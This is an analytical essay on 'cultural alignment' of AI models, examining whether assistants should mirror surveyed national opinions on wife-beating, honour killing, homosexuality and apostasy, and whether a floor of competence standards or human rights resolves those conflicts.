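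Tao and colleagues give a good example of why people might want cultural alignment. Many people write in English for work but want to express their own values, and an assistant could make their emails and posts sound more supportive of gender equity than the writers are. When a model drafts something in a person's name, the opinions should be that person's. But this is a reason to match the writer, not the writer's country. If a Jordanian who rejects honour killing asked for help with a newspaper article against it, an assistant that wrote as a typical Jordanian would misrepresent that person's views.

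A model can do harm even when it matches the writer's views perfectly. A father might ask for help with a letter urging his sons to punish their sister for shaming the family. The opinions in the letter would be his own, but the model would have made it more persuasive.

The same difficulty arises with wife-beating. Suppose a husband sets his assistant to reflect his values and asks whether he may hit his wife for arguing with him, and it says he may. His wife may have set her own assistant to reject wife-beating, but her settings don't affect the advice he gets. User choice works well for questions such as how to observe a religious holiday, where the person choosing lives with most of the consequences. But families who kill for honour and states that execute converts impose the consequences on someone else.

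An assistant steered by the answers of a wife who accepts beatings would confirm that her husband has a right to hit her. Respecting the choice she makes for herself doesn't require the assistant to agree that he has that right.

Steering also requires a default. A woman who has just learned that her relatives plan to kill her may open a chatbot for the first time, with no settings and no history. If the developer's default for her country is the surveyed majority's view, steerability does not help her. If the default is to protect her life whatever the majority thinks, the developer has based it on something other than the survey. When a user does choose a setting, the model represents that user rather than a population.

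### Setting limits on representation

Altman supported customisation within a limit. He told Axios that the answer would be no if a country said that "all gay people should be killed on sight", because that is "well out of bounds". He added that there were probably other things he personally disagreed with but a different culture might not, and that OpenAI would have to be "somewhat uncomfortable" with some uses of its tools.

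It isn't clear whether this limit applies to where OpenAI operates or to what ChatGPT says. A week later, Axios' *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold* (2024) presented the same remark as an example of when OpenAI would not enter a market. It also quoted Altman as saying that many governments have different beliefs from OpenAI's but that there can still be "enough common ground". If the limit only concerns markets, OpenAI could offer ChatGPT in a country that imprisons gay people, and the remark doesn't settle what ChatGPT would tell users there about the law.

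The example is also too extreme to settle the cases that arise in practice, such as the prison terms for gay sex in Uganda and Niger, or the majority of Namibians who oppose equal rights for homosexuals. It is unclear from Altman's remarks whether ChatGPT could agree with any of these positions, or with trying and executing people for leaving Islam.

In Altman's example, a country wants gay people killed, and he would refuse anyway. This shows that he didn't regard a country's values as the final authority. Those values can't be his reason for refusing, so he must be relying on another standard, which he didn't name. He was answering questions on a stage, so we shouldn't expect a complete policy, and the interview is now almost three years old.

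Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, made a related complaint to Axios. She accepts that one set of values is unlikely to suit the whole world, but wants AI companies to disclose how they choose values and whom they consult, especially in countries known to violate human rights. Disclosure would at least let a Ugandan user find out whether a company's assistant may defend prison for gay people, though the company would still have to decide which views its assistant may defend.

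Some researchers build limits into their data. To make a training set, Kashyap and colleagues had GPT-4.1 answer 1,769 prompts about culture. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, then checked the answers, which had to be helpful, harmless and honest to pass. If every candidate answer to a prompt failed, GPT-4.1 tried again with feedback, and the researchers discarded the prompt if the new answers kept failing. They ended up with 1,500 prompts.

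This may not be a limit independent of local opinion, because Kashyap and colleagues describe the three criteria as "culturally mediated", meaning that how to interpret them depends on local norms. Their example is whether families should serve alcohol at gatherings, where it makes sense for the right answer to vary, unlike with wife-beating. To pass the harmlessness check, an answer must avoid material that is unsafe, biased or culturally insensitive. Telling a Guinean husband that he may beat his wife should fail as unsafe, but telling him that a widely accepted practice in his country is wrong might fail as insensitive. An evasive answer could be the most likely to pass. If local norms also determine what counts as harm, even the answer permitting him to beat his wife could pass. Kashyap and colleagues don't claim to resolve disagreements between cultures, and their prompts are mostly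 about subjects such as festivals and food, so their filter may never have been applied to a case like this.

*CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) relies more openly on rights. It describes values as varying across cultures and not as universal truths, but it also reports taking a "rights-based approach" to building its dataset. The 699 statements on immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare and surrogacy come from governments, civil rights groups and national news agencies, and the dataset doesn't use the majority's opinion in each country as the reference.

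Pistilli and colleagues' choice of countries kept some conflicts out of their dataset. The statements on LGBTQI rights come from Germany, Italy, France, Canada and Türkiye, none of which criminalises homosexuality. In Uganda, documents from the government and from gay rights groups would contradict each other. The researchers could include both, because they want to study how models respond to different statements. A developer training a model to give advice would have to decide which to follow, and "official and authoritative" would not be a good enough criterion where the state itself commits the violation.

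### Leaving the worst questions out

A developer could match a model to a population on most questions and leave out those where the majority endorses a wrong. Several research teams have in effect left out some of these questions, as the table shows.

| Study | Survey questions used | Questions close to the four practices |
|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 10 | Whether homosexuality is justifiable |
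| AlKhamissi and colleagues | 30 | None on wife-beating or homosexuality |
| Li and colleagues | 50 | None on wife-beating, but one on whether homosexual couples are as good parents as others |
| Choenni and Shutova | 237 | Keeps the survey's category of ethical values and norms |

None of these researchers gives an ethical reason for their choice of questions. AlKhamissi and colleagues wanted questions on diverse themes that left room for cultural variation. Li and colleagues asked cultural experts and language models about the questions and kept those on which both were equally confident. Choenni and Shutova excluded two categories, but only because they couldn't put the questions in the format they needed. It would therefore be wrong to present the omissions as a safeguard these researchers designed.

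A model can still answer a question that was omitted from its training data. Li and colleagues trained their models on 50 survey questions and reworded versions of them. They want the models to generalise, so they tested them on tasks such as detecting hate speech and threats. The survey questions include whether men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, whether university matters more for boys than for girls, and whether the only acceptable religion is one's own. A model that has learned a country's answers to these may well infer an answer about wife-beating, with the same risk of error as in Choenni and Shutova's method.

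Leaving answers out of a test can also distort what it measures. AlKhamissi and colleagues paired each Egyptian respondent with an American of the same sex, age, class, education and marital status. For their main results, they excluded a question whenever both members of a pair had given the same answer. This helps to test whether a model can tell two cultures apart, and they also published results without the exclusion. But consider what the rule would do to the World Values Survey's question on wife-beating in Pakistan and the United States, where 71% and 87% answered "never justifiable". If the two members of a pair answered independently, both would say "never" in this share of pairs:

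0.71 × 0.87 = 0.62

The rule excludes all of those pairs and leaves at most 38%. In 9% of all pairs (0.71 × 0.13), the Pakistani said "never" and the American didn't. Pakistanis who said "never" would therefore make up only about a quarter of the remaining pairs, so a model that always answered "never" for Pakistan would score only about 25%, even though it would be right about 71% of Pakistanis. Using this score as a training target would push the model away from a judgement that most Pakistanis and most Americans share.

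Refusals can disappear from the results too. GPT-3.5 would not rate homosexuality when Tao and colleagues asked it to answer as a person living in Libya, so they dropped Libya from that model's results. They also excluded Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan from the whole comparison because each lacked valid survey answers to at least one of the ten questions. These are normal ways to handle missing data. But when a question is about punishing gay people, declining to speak for the majority might be the best thing a model could do, and a refusal cannot be counted in its favor under this method.

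A developer who deliberately leaves out harmful questions must first decide which ones are harmful. The survey data can't be used to decide this, because a country's answers on wife-beating look no different from its answers on trust in banks. Someone has to judge that one majority opinion is harmless and the other is not, which requires a standard other than representation, even if the developer never states it. The model will also still need an answer when a user raises an excluded subject.

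### Looking for considered values behind the survey answers

Supporters often acknowledge that surveys are an imperfect guide to what people value. Durmus and colleagues note that opinions change, that surveys may not represent everyone in a society, and that it is unclear what to do when people within a country disagree. Choenni and Shutova write that alignment should account for different social groups within a country, and that deciding whose values a model should follow is beyond the scope of their paper. A supporter could build on this to argue that a model should represent the values people would hold after reflection, which might not include support for wife-beating or executing converts.

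*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) goes furthest in looking for a better source. It found that training on the World Values Survey alone can make models' versions of different cultures too similar and interfere with the models' factual knowledge. Adding Wikipedia articles helped, and adding NormAd, a collection of short stories about everyday etiquette in many countries, helped more. The added material made the versions more distinct.

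A country's considered values need not be distinctive, however. On wife-beating, "never justifiable" is the most common answer in many very different countries. Models for those countries should therefore agree on this question, and a method that rewards differences between cultures could make their answers worse.

Describing a situation in more detail also does not reliably lead people to reject violence. In Tsai and colleagues' Ugandan experiment, extra detail raised acceptance of wife-beating when the wife had acted on purpose and lowered it when she had an excuse. A model trained on stories could become more or less accepting of wife-beating than one trained on survey answers, depending on which stories the developer chose.

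AlKhamissi and colleagues wrote a prompt that has the model consider, before answering, how members of a culture see a question, how outsiders see it, and how a person's class, experience and values affect their answer. This brought GPT-3.5's answers slightly closer to those of Egyptian respondents. But it is a better way to predict what a particular Egyptian told an interviewer. It doesn't prompt the model to consider what that person would think after hearing from a convert or reading the arguments for religious freedom.

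Someone who appeals to considered values has to be willing to accept what people conclude. Egyptians might deliberate for a month, and most of them might still want to execute people who leave Islam. A supporter who would want an AI to agree still uses representation as the standard, with considered opinion in place of survey answers, while one who would not has been relying on a different standard all along. Better evidence about what people think would be valuable in either case, since some of the worst survey results may overstate what people really want. It can reduce the number of hard cases but may not remove them all.

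### Letting the surveyed answer stand

The remaining response is to accept the conclusion and let a representative AI for Afghanistan describe honour killing as often justified. None of the researchers discussed above defends this response.

Li and colleagues come closest to defending the four practices. They write that they "remain neutral towards the opinions of all different cultures", and add in a footnote that they respect all opinions in different cultures. They illustrate cultural difference with the statement that men make better political leaders than women. In their example, the correct answer is "disagree" for an English-speaking model and "strongly agree" for an Arabic one. Believing that men make better leaders is not itself a rights violation, so the example does not defend any of the four practices, but nothing in their stated position would exclude the practices.

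The models are not neutral, even if the researchers who train them are. Li and colleagues criticise GPT-3.5 for long answers that consider several perspectives and call for respect, and they prefer their own models' clear, direct opinions. A user of the Arabic model would therefore get the population's opinion as the model's own answer, which endorses that opinion rather than reporting it. Training one of these models cost about $6, so many people could afford to build one.

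Applied to honour killing, their neutral method could teach a model to say that the practice is sometimes justified. Their Arabic model represents Jordan and Iraq, and they treat the average of the two countries' answers as correct. On a scale from 1 for "never justified" to 4 for "often justified", Pew's results for killing a woman average about 2.3 in Jordan and 2.9 in Iraq, excluding people who gave no answer. The average of the two is 2.6, which is closest to "sometimes justified". The model would learn to give that answer to every Arabic-speaking user, including those in countries that neither survey sample represents.

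Li and colleagues did not use this question, and Pew worded it differently in Iraq. Li and colleagues also check whether countries' answers are consistent before combining them, so they might have decided that Jordan's and Iraq's differed too much to combine. But separate models would not have solved the problem. The average answer is closest to "sometimes justified" in Iraq and "rarely justified" in Jordan, so neither model would be trained to answer "never".

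In their prompt, AlKhamissi and colleagues tell the model that no culture is "better" than another and that an understanding of cultural relativism is crucial. They use this instruction to help the model understand the person it is imitating, so it doesn't have to be read as support for accepting the surveyed answer. Anthropologists have long set aside their own moral views to understand a practice without concluding that it is right, and one who explains why a family killed a daughter can still testify against the family.

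The ethics statement by AlKhamissi and colleagues is harder to interpret. They warn that AI systems not aligned with cultural values fail or even harm the people they are supposed to help. That is plausible for an assistant that ignores how families in Egypt make decisions, but if an Afghan woman's relatives want to kill her, an assistant that shared their values would be the one harming her. AlKhamissi and colleagues would surely agree, but to exclude her case they would have to say which cultural values they mean, or whom an assistant is supposed to help when members of the same culture want different things.

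Someone could defend the surveyed answer more directly by asking what right a company in San Francisco has to overrule most Egyptians. The question is serious because a company that refuses to adapt its system imposes its judgement on people who never chose it. Axios reports that governments already press AI companies to adapt their systems to different sensibilities, including on women's and LGBTQ rights, and it expects some governments to demand less criticism of themselves.

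But a company that complies is making a judgement too. If its assistant tells an Egyptian official that converts should die, the company has sided with the majority against the convert, who didn't choose the company either. Egyptians can vote, argue and pass laws without a foreign company's chatbot agreeing with them, and the chatbot can still report accurately what most of them believe. A people's right to decide its own laws may be a reason for the company not to interfere with those decisions, but it is not a reason for the company's assistant to recommend an execution.

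## Whether a fixed floor of rights or standards solves the problem

Most supporters of cultural alignment would probably accept some limit on what a representative AI may endorse, so the choice of limit matters a lot. A developer could set a *floor*, a set of limits that a model keeps whatever the surveyed population prefers, and match the population's preferences only within those limits. Kazeev and Phan, who cite many of the same survey findings, propose a floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Other researchers would use human rights.

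### A floor of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness

Kazeev and Phan propose that a model should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. Developers should judge its advice by results, such as whether a patient recovers, rather than by whether the user liked it. The model must pursue this goal accurately, honestly and lawfully. For example, it can write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. If it can't help within these limits, it should decline.

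They then sort cultural differences into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Language, formality, holidays, diet | Adapts to the user |
| Legitimate trade-offs | Individualism or collectivism, growth or conservation | Adapts its advice, or presents the range of reasonable views |
| Violations of the floor | "Bribery is fine here", a population's misogyny | Does not adapt |

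A value belongs in the middle tier if no external benchmark makes one side clearly correct and a model could adopt either side while remaining competent, accurate, honest and lawful.

One objection to a fixed floor is that it comes from experts, while aggregated preferences at least come from the public. Kazeev and Phan reply that a legitimate process can produce bad norms, and that "human preferences" in practice means the preferences of whichever annotators a company paid, which outsiders can rarely inspect. They would publish the floor with reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. The point about annotators is a good reply to a company that relies on them, but it is weaker against representative AI, because the World Values Survey publishes its questions and results and tries to sample whole populations.

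Another objection is that the floor is a Western product. Kazeev and Phan grant that it comes from a particular tradition, but argue that its origin matters less than what developers can check it against. They can check accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against the model's own internal estimates, and lawfulness against how predictably rules apply. Values such as gender roles have no such external benchmark, so a developer who wanted a model to have them could only add up opinions. This defence of the four standards is reasonable, but it makes them harder to use against wife-beating.

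### The four practices under this floor

Kazeev and Phan write as though their commitments would keep a model from endorsing domestic violence, but it is unclear which one would. A model committed to accuracy would correct a husband who claims that beatings do no harm. But it would have nothing to correct in "a husband may beat his wife if she argues", because that is a moral claim, not a factual one.

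Kazeev and Phan measure competence by success at the user's goal, and treat the choice of a contested goal as a legitimate trade-off. If a husband wants a happier marriage, there is plenty of evidence that hitting his wife won't help. But if he wants obedience and fear produces it, the competence standard gives no grounds for objecting. Honesty doesn't help much either, since it only requires a model's statements to match its internal estimates, and training on Guinean survey answers could change those estimates too.

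Lawfulness would stop a model from helping with a beating only where the law forbids it. The Penal Code that northern Nigeria adopted around independence lets a husband "correct" his wife if custom allows it and he doesn't cause grievous hurt, although some states have since replaced it. If gender roles have no external benchmark, a husband's right to discipline his wife seems to pass Kazeev and Phan's first test for a legitimate trade-off, though they clearly don't want that result.

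The table applies the floor to all four practices.

| Practice | What the floor blocks | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Wife-beating | Claiming that it is harmless, or helping with it where it is illegal | Agreeing that a husband has the right |
| Honour killing | Helping with a killing or hiding it from the police | Agreeing afterwards that the family was right |
| Punishing homosexuality | Presenting homosexuality as an illness | Agreeing with a prison sentence that the law prescribes |
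| Executing people who leave Islam | Helping a mob or a vigilante | Drafting a clear law that courts would apply to everyone |

The floor works best on honour killing, because killing is a crime and letting some killers off lightly is the kind of selective enforcement that Kazeev and Phan oppose. But lawfulness mainly restricts what a model helps people do, and a nephew who asks whether his uncle was right to kill a cousin ten years ago isn't asking for help with a crime.

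Homosexuality is the harder test, because in Uganda and dozens of other countries the law itself punishes it. Kazeev and Phan anticipate this problem by defining lawfulness as rules that apply predictably to citizens and the state alike, and by rejecting "blind obedience to every statute". A model also doesn't have to carry out every lawful request. So their floor doesn't require a chatbot in Kampala to defend Uganda's law or to report a gay couple to the police.

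That answers the charge that lawfulness forces a model to side with the majority, but it doesn't give the model a reason to side with the couple. A government could enforce a ban on gay sex predictably and impersonally. Kazeev and Phan refer readers to a later discussion of unjust statutes, but the only kind they work through there is a statute that compels a model to state a falsehood. That discussion doesn't cover a law that imprisons people for homosexuality, which is unjust but doesn't require a model to say anything false.

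The couple might also ask how to avoid arrest. Kazeev and Phan don't want models to help people evade "legitimate adjudication", but they distinguish civil disobedience from self-interested crimes such as fraud and intimidation. Presumably they would let the model help the couple. But calling a trial for gay sex illegitimate requires a view about what the law may punish, and that view can't be derived from predictability.

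For apostasy, the emphasis on predictability could even favour the worse policy. In Egypt, a statute that prescribed death for apostasy, defined the offence precisely, guaranteed a trial and applied to everyone would be more predictable than the present administrative obstacles to conversion, but it would be much worse for converts.

Kazeev and Phan could respond in two ways. They mention that "safety boundaries against lawful-but-harmful outputs remain", and those boundaries might cover all four practices. But then their proposal would depend on the boundaries to rule the practices out, and the paper doesn't specify what the boundaries contain. They could also argue that these practices make societies poorer and less stable, as they argue about corruption. That may be true, but it is an odd reason to oppose executing converts, since it would no longer apply if a country that executed them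 turned out to be prosperous. Their proposal is a good standard for advice on medicine, business or public administration, but for these four practices it needs a further rule about what people may do to one another.

### The case for human rights

Human rights provide that rule. A wife has a right to security of person regardless of her husband's goals or what local law allows. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and its later interpretation also cover the other three practices.

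In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that designing AI around one moral theory would impose it on people who reasonably reject it. But people with different theories can agree on a principle for different reasons, which the political philosopher John Rawls called an "overlapping consensus". One person may oppose torture because they believe human life is sacred, and another because they trust no government with the power. Gabriel thinks human rights are a promising candidate for such a consensus, with support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. He would let AI follow a society's own principles of justice up to a point, but says developers may need to build in constraints against oppressive practices even where those practices have wide support.

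*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) argues that agreement on a short list of protections is more realistic than agreement on the whole of human values, because practically all countries protect life, physical integrity and property to some extent, and their courts and police have made those protections fairly precise.

In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) respond to the complaint that human rights are a Western imposition. The committee that drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights included representatives from China, Chile, India, Lebanon and the Soviet Union. Western governments have sometimes used the language of rights strategically, but so have anti-colonial movements and opponents of authoritarian regimes used it for their own causes. Prabhakaran and colleagues also answer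 relativists, arguing that rights are a minimal response to threats people face in every modern society, and that communities can build on them in their own ways.

Human rights law mostly governs how states treat individuals, so Gabriel thinks it is unclear how to apply it to an AI. Prabhakaran and colleagues point to the UN's 2011 principles on business, under which companies have a responsibility to respect human rights and to look for risks in advance. Those principles don't settle everything a chatbot should say, but an assistant telling a husband he may beat his wife is an obvious risk for a company to look for.

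The surveyed countries have also made their own commitments. Afghanistan, Egypt, Guinea, Iraq, Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and Uganda are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty based on the declaration. The covenant protects life, privacy and the freedom to adopt a religion of one's choice, and allows the death penalty only for "the most serious crimes". In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, stated that a country may never execute anyone for homosexuality or apostasy. A developer who holds a model for Egypt to this standard can therefore say that Egypt accepted it.

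### What governments signed and what their people believe

Egypt's acceptance of the covenant was a decision by its government. Iraq ratified the covenant in 1971 and Afghanistan joined in 1983, both under governments that had not been freely elected. Ratification creates legal obligations, but a survey is better evidence of what Iraqis or Afghans value. A supporter of representative AI could fairly object if a developer rejected a survey of Afghans in favour of a decision by a Soviet-backed regime.

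Governments also attach conditions. When Egypt ratified the covenant, it declared that it had taken sharia into account and found no conflict, which leaves room to argue about what the freedom to adopt a religion means there. Pakistan ratified in 2010 with broad reservations, including one on religious freedom, but withdrew most of them the next year after other states protested. Malaysia has never joined. Non-Muslim countries attach conditions too. When the United States ratified in 1992, it reserved the right to use the death penalty.

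The regional charters show how far governments agree when they write their own standards. Zhou and colleagues checked models' answers against three of these charters and describe most of the articles as fundamentally similar. The articles are similar on life, torture and equality in general, but not on all four practices.

| Practice | Arab Charter (2004) | African Charter (1981) | ASEAN Declaration (2012) |
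|---|---|---|---|
| Wife-beating | States must prohibit all family violence, especially against women and children | Not mentioned, but a 2003 protocol on women's rights bans it | Not mentioned, but a separate 2013 declaration condemns it |
| Honour killing | Right to life | Right to life | Right to life |
| Punishing homosexuality | Sexual orientation is not on a closed list of banned grounds for discrimination | Not listed, but "other status" leaves the list open | Not listed, but "other status" leaves the list open |
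| Executing people who leave Islam | Freedom of religion, with no stated right to change it | Freedom of conscience, with no stated right to change religion | Freedom of religion, with no stated right to change it |

The League of Arab States' *Arab Charter on Human Rights* (2004) addresses family violence more explicitly than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. LSE notes that the charter doesn't directly recognise a woman's right to live free of violence, and that critics find its protection of women too limited. Campaigners can still use its clause on family violence when they report to the committee that monitors the charter. The charter also places equality between men and women within a framework set by sharia and other laws.

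The Arab Charter is much weaker on apostasy. Article 30 allows restrictions on freedom of religion only "as provided for by law", so a law against apostasy could satisfy it. States may not suspend the article even in an emergency, but an ordinary statute can narrow it at any time. Saudi Arabia, which abstained from the universal declaration in 1948, could therefore ratify the charter without promising anyone the right to leave Islam. It did so in April 2009, according to Gulf Migration's *Arab Charter on Human Rights*.

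The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights protects religious practice "subject to law and order". In a decision that IHRDA publishes, the African Commission, which monitors the charter, interprets this protection as covering both the freedom to profess a religion and the freedom to practise it. A convert could argue that this includes professing a new faith, but the text doesn't settle whether it does. Before the governments of South-East Asia adopted the ASEAN declaration in 2012, 62 civil society groups asked for its postponement because the draft fell below international standards (HRonlinePH, *Civil society rejects flawed ASEAN Human Rights Declaration*, 2012).

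A developer therefore has to choose between two kinds of human-rights floor. The first contains only what all the charters share. It would rule out wife-beating and honour killing, and the developer could truthfully say that it has support from every region, but it would leave open whether homosexuality and apostasy may be punished. The second follows the Universal Declaration and the UN's interpretation of the treaties. It covers all four practices, but the developer couldn't truthfully say that every region agreed to it.

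Regional standards can also move away from the universal one. In June 2026, 20 countries at a conference of African parliamentarians in Accra endorsed a draft African Charter on Family, Sovereignty and Values, which would protect traditional norms from what its organisers call foreign ideologies (allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026)). South Africa and Mozambique declined, and South Africa's delegates said some provisions conflict with their country's Bill of Rights. In September the African Union had neither received nor scheduled the draft, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *Anti-rights Charter Faces 'Very Long Process' To Reach African Union*. Later that month, a leading proponent claimed the support of 40 countries and hoped to submit the draft to the African Union in February 2027, according to allAfrica (2026). The draft may never be adopted, but if a developer defined the floor as whatever the region's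 own charters protect, a new charter could lower it.

### What justifies the floor if people don't agree

The surveys are a problem for the argument from consensus. If most Egyptians favour executing people who leave Islam, there is no overlapping consensus among Egyptians on the freedom to change religion. Gabriel himself warns that talk of a consensus on AI principles may be premature, because shared words can hide disagreement about what they mean. For example, Egyptians support both "freedom of religion" in general and the death penalty for apostasy.

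Consensus therefore gives the floor its strongest support on questions where a model that matched public opinion wouldn't need one. Most people everywhere reject murder, so such a model would too. Where a majority rejects part of the floor, the developer needs to justify that part with an argument that doesn't depend on how many people already agree.

Rawls offers an argument for a floor, which Gabriel discusses as a separate approach. In this thought experiment, people choose rules for AI without knowing their own beliefs or social position. Someone who might turn out to be the convert, and doesn't know whether they will believe in Islam, has a strong reason to reject a rule that lets an assistant recommend executing converts. Someone who might be the wife has a similar reason to reject advice that permits beatings. Nobody can survey people in this position, and some believers would refuse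 to set their faith aside even in imagination. But the argument does at least explain why a person who suffers from a practice should count for more than one vote among millions.

A floor also has to be applied to particular cases. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that written principles such as "be helpful and harmless" name a conflict between values but don't resolve it. The Universal Declaration has the same problem. Article 29, which *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) reproduces, allows legal limits on rights to meet "the just requirements of morality, public order and the general welfare". A Ugandan legislator could cite public morality to defend prison for gay sex. Article 30 partly addresses this, since under it nothing in the declaration gives a state the right to destroy the rights the declaration protects. In *Toonen*, the UN Human Rights Committee also refused to treat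 moral questions as purely domestic. Otherwise, any majority could cancel a right by calling its exercise immoral.

Models given the same rights standard can still disagree widely about borderline cases. Raad and colleagues gave four models the same instructions for classifying 711 answers that human graders had marked as mixed. OpenAI's model judged that 62% of them conflicted with the declaration, while Fanar found no conflict in 91% of those it judged.

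People disagree about scores too. Two people rated 100 model responses for Samway and colleagues on the study's five-point scale, and their scores matched only 56% of the time, though 95% were within a point of each other.

Such disagreements matter for cases like detaining someone over a credible threat, but less for the four practices, which are easy to judge. A woman's life, for example, clearly matters more than her family's reputation.

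### Practices that majorities in rich countries accept

If a floor overrules only Afghans, Egyptians and Ugandans, they have good reason to suspect that it is just Western opinion. Kazeev and Phan insist that their floor also overrules majorities in rich countries. Their main European example is a survey in which 68% agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. But someone can agree with that as a complaint, so it doesn't show that Europeans approve of bribery. Corporal punishment, the death penalty and torture are better tests of whether the floor overrules rich countries too.

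**Corporal punishment.** In the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, the share who agreed that a child sometimes needs "a good, hard spanking" fell from 84% in 1986 to about 70% in 2014, and it may be lower now. Kazeev and Phan cite a count of more than 130 jurisdictions, including the United States and England, where parents may still legally hit their children.

The Universal Declaration doesn't mention corporal punishment, so the objection relies on how UN committees later interpreted it, as it does for laws against homosexuality. The Committee on the Rights of the Child concluded in 2006 that countries must ban all corporal punishment, including at home. The United States is the only UN member that hasn't ratified the children's rights convention, but a developer who uses those committees' interpretations to overrule Ugandans can't consistently ignore them when the parents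 are Texan. End Corporal Punishment's *Arab Charter on Human Rights* points out that the charter requires states to prohibit violence against children within the family, which makes it stricter on this than American law.

Gallup found in October 2025 that 52% of Americans favoured the death penalty for murder, the lowest figure in about five decades. In a Japanese government survey from late 2024, 83% called the death penalty unavoidable. Human rights law treats executing murderers differently from executing apostates. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights pushes countries towards abolition, but it allows those that still have the death penalty to use it for the most serious crimes, which the UN committee limits to intentional killing. A model could therefore reflect differences between Japanese and Norwegian opinion on executing murderers while rejecting the execution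 of apostates everywhere.

The distinction between executing murderers and executing converts is defensible, because a murderer has killed someone and a convert has only changed their mind. But it conveniently permits the majority view in rich countries. A developer who thinks the right to life rules out all executions would have to overrule most Japanese people too.

In a March 2016 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 63% of Americans said torturing suspected terrorists for information was often or sometimes justified. When Pew asked later that year whether torture was acceptable in some circumstances in anti-terrorism efforts, 48% said yes and 49% said no. Both polls are a decade old, and only the first found majority support. If the first is right, the share of Americans who accepted torturing suspects was larger than the share of Afghans who accepted honour killing, although the questions differ too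 much for a strict comparison.

The law is clearer on torture than on either of the other two practices. Article 5 of the declaration bans it, and Raad and colleagues note that international law permits no exceptions. So a model with a human-rights floor must tell an American interrogator that he may not torture a suspect, even if most Americans would let him.

A developer can check that it applies rights evenly by deciding how to interpret them before looking at which countries' majorities would lose. Samway and colleagues found some evidence of uneven treatment: models were more willing to accept limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as health care and education, than on civil and political ones. That resembles the position of the United States, which has never ratified the treaty on economic and social rights. The difference may not be bias, though, since a lack of money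 can force a government to ration health care but not to torture people.

### What representation still contributes

A supporter of cultural alignment can accept an evenly applied floor and still keep most of the programme. Kazeev and Phan think that a floor "permits far more than it rules out". The alignment score from Liu and colleagues' 144 survey questions gives a sense of scale. In the Afghan example, always answering "never justified" on honour killing scored 0.42. Suppose a model scored that badly on four questions because of its floor and matched the population perfectly on the other 140:

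(140 × 1 + 4 × 0.42) / 144 = 0.98

That is a closer match than any of the scores quoted from that study for actual models. A developer could therefore build an assistant that respects rights and still resembles Afghans in most other ways. It could reflect Afghan views on hospitality, family obligations, work or the care of elderly parents, which would make it more useful.

A model also needs guidance beyond human rights. Gabriel observes that rights against harm have wide support but narrow scope, because they rule out certain actions but don't establish which of the remaining options a model should recommend. No right determines whether a daughter should take a job abroad or stay near her parents. Surveys can't settle that either, but they can show a model which considerations she is likely to care about.

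Critics can accept all of this and reply that the number of questions doesn't matter. Once a floor overrules the population on apostasy, the model's answers on other subjects also stand only because the floor permits them, so something other than representation has decided which majority opinions count. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which favours AI that can represent many conceptions of a good life, accepts much the same point, that designing an AI means making a moral choice where values fundamentally conflict. It proposes anchoring that choice in values that at least don't rule out liberty and pluralism.

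The critics are right about authority, but representation can still matter under a fixed floor. Namibia's courts can strike down laws that violate the constitution, and its parliament still represents voters. A supporter has to give up the claim that matching a population is enough to make an AI's values acceptable.

Namibians elected the assembly that wrote their constitution, but a company writes the floor for its own model. Publishing the floor and letting people contest it, as Kazeev and Phan suggest, would help, and so would involving people outside the company's home country. Those people could reasonably influence the contested parts, such as whether the floor should cover spanking or the death penalty for murder. But it would no longer be a floor if they could also vote to remove the protection for converts.

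Local knowledge can also affect how a model explains a limit. If a husband in Amman asks whether he may hit his wife, the model should say no, as it would in Chicago. It can tell him, without needing to cite American opinion, that Jordan has ratified an Arab charter that requires the state to prohibit violence within the family.
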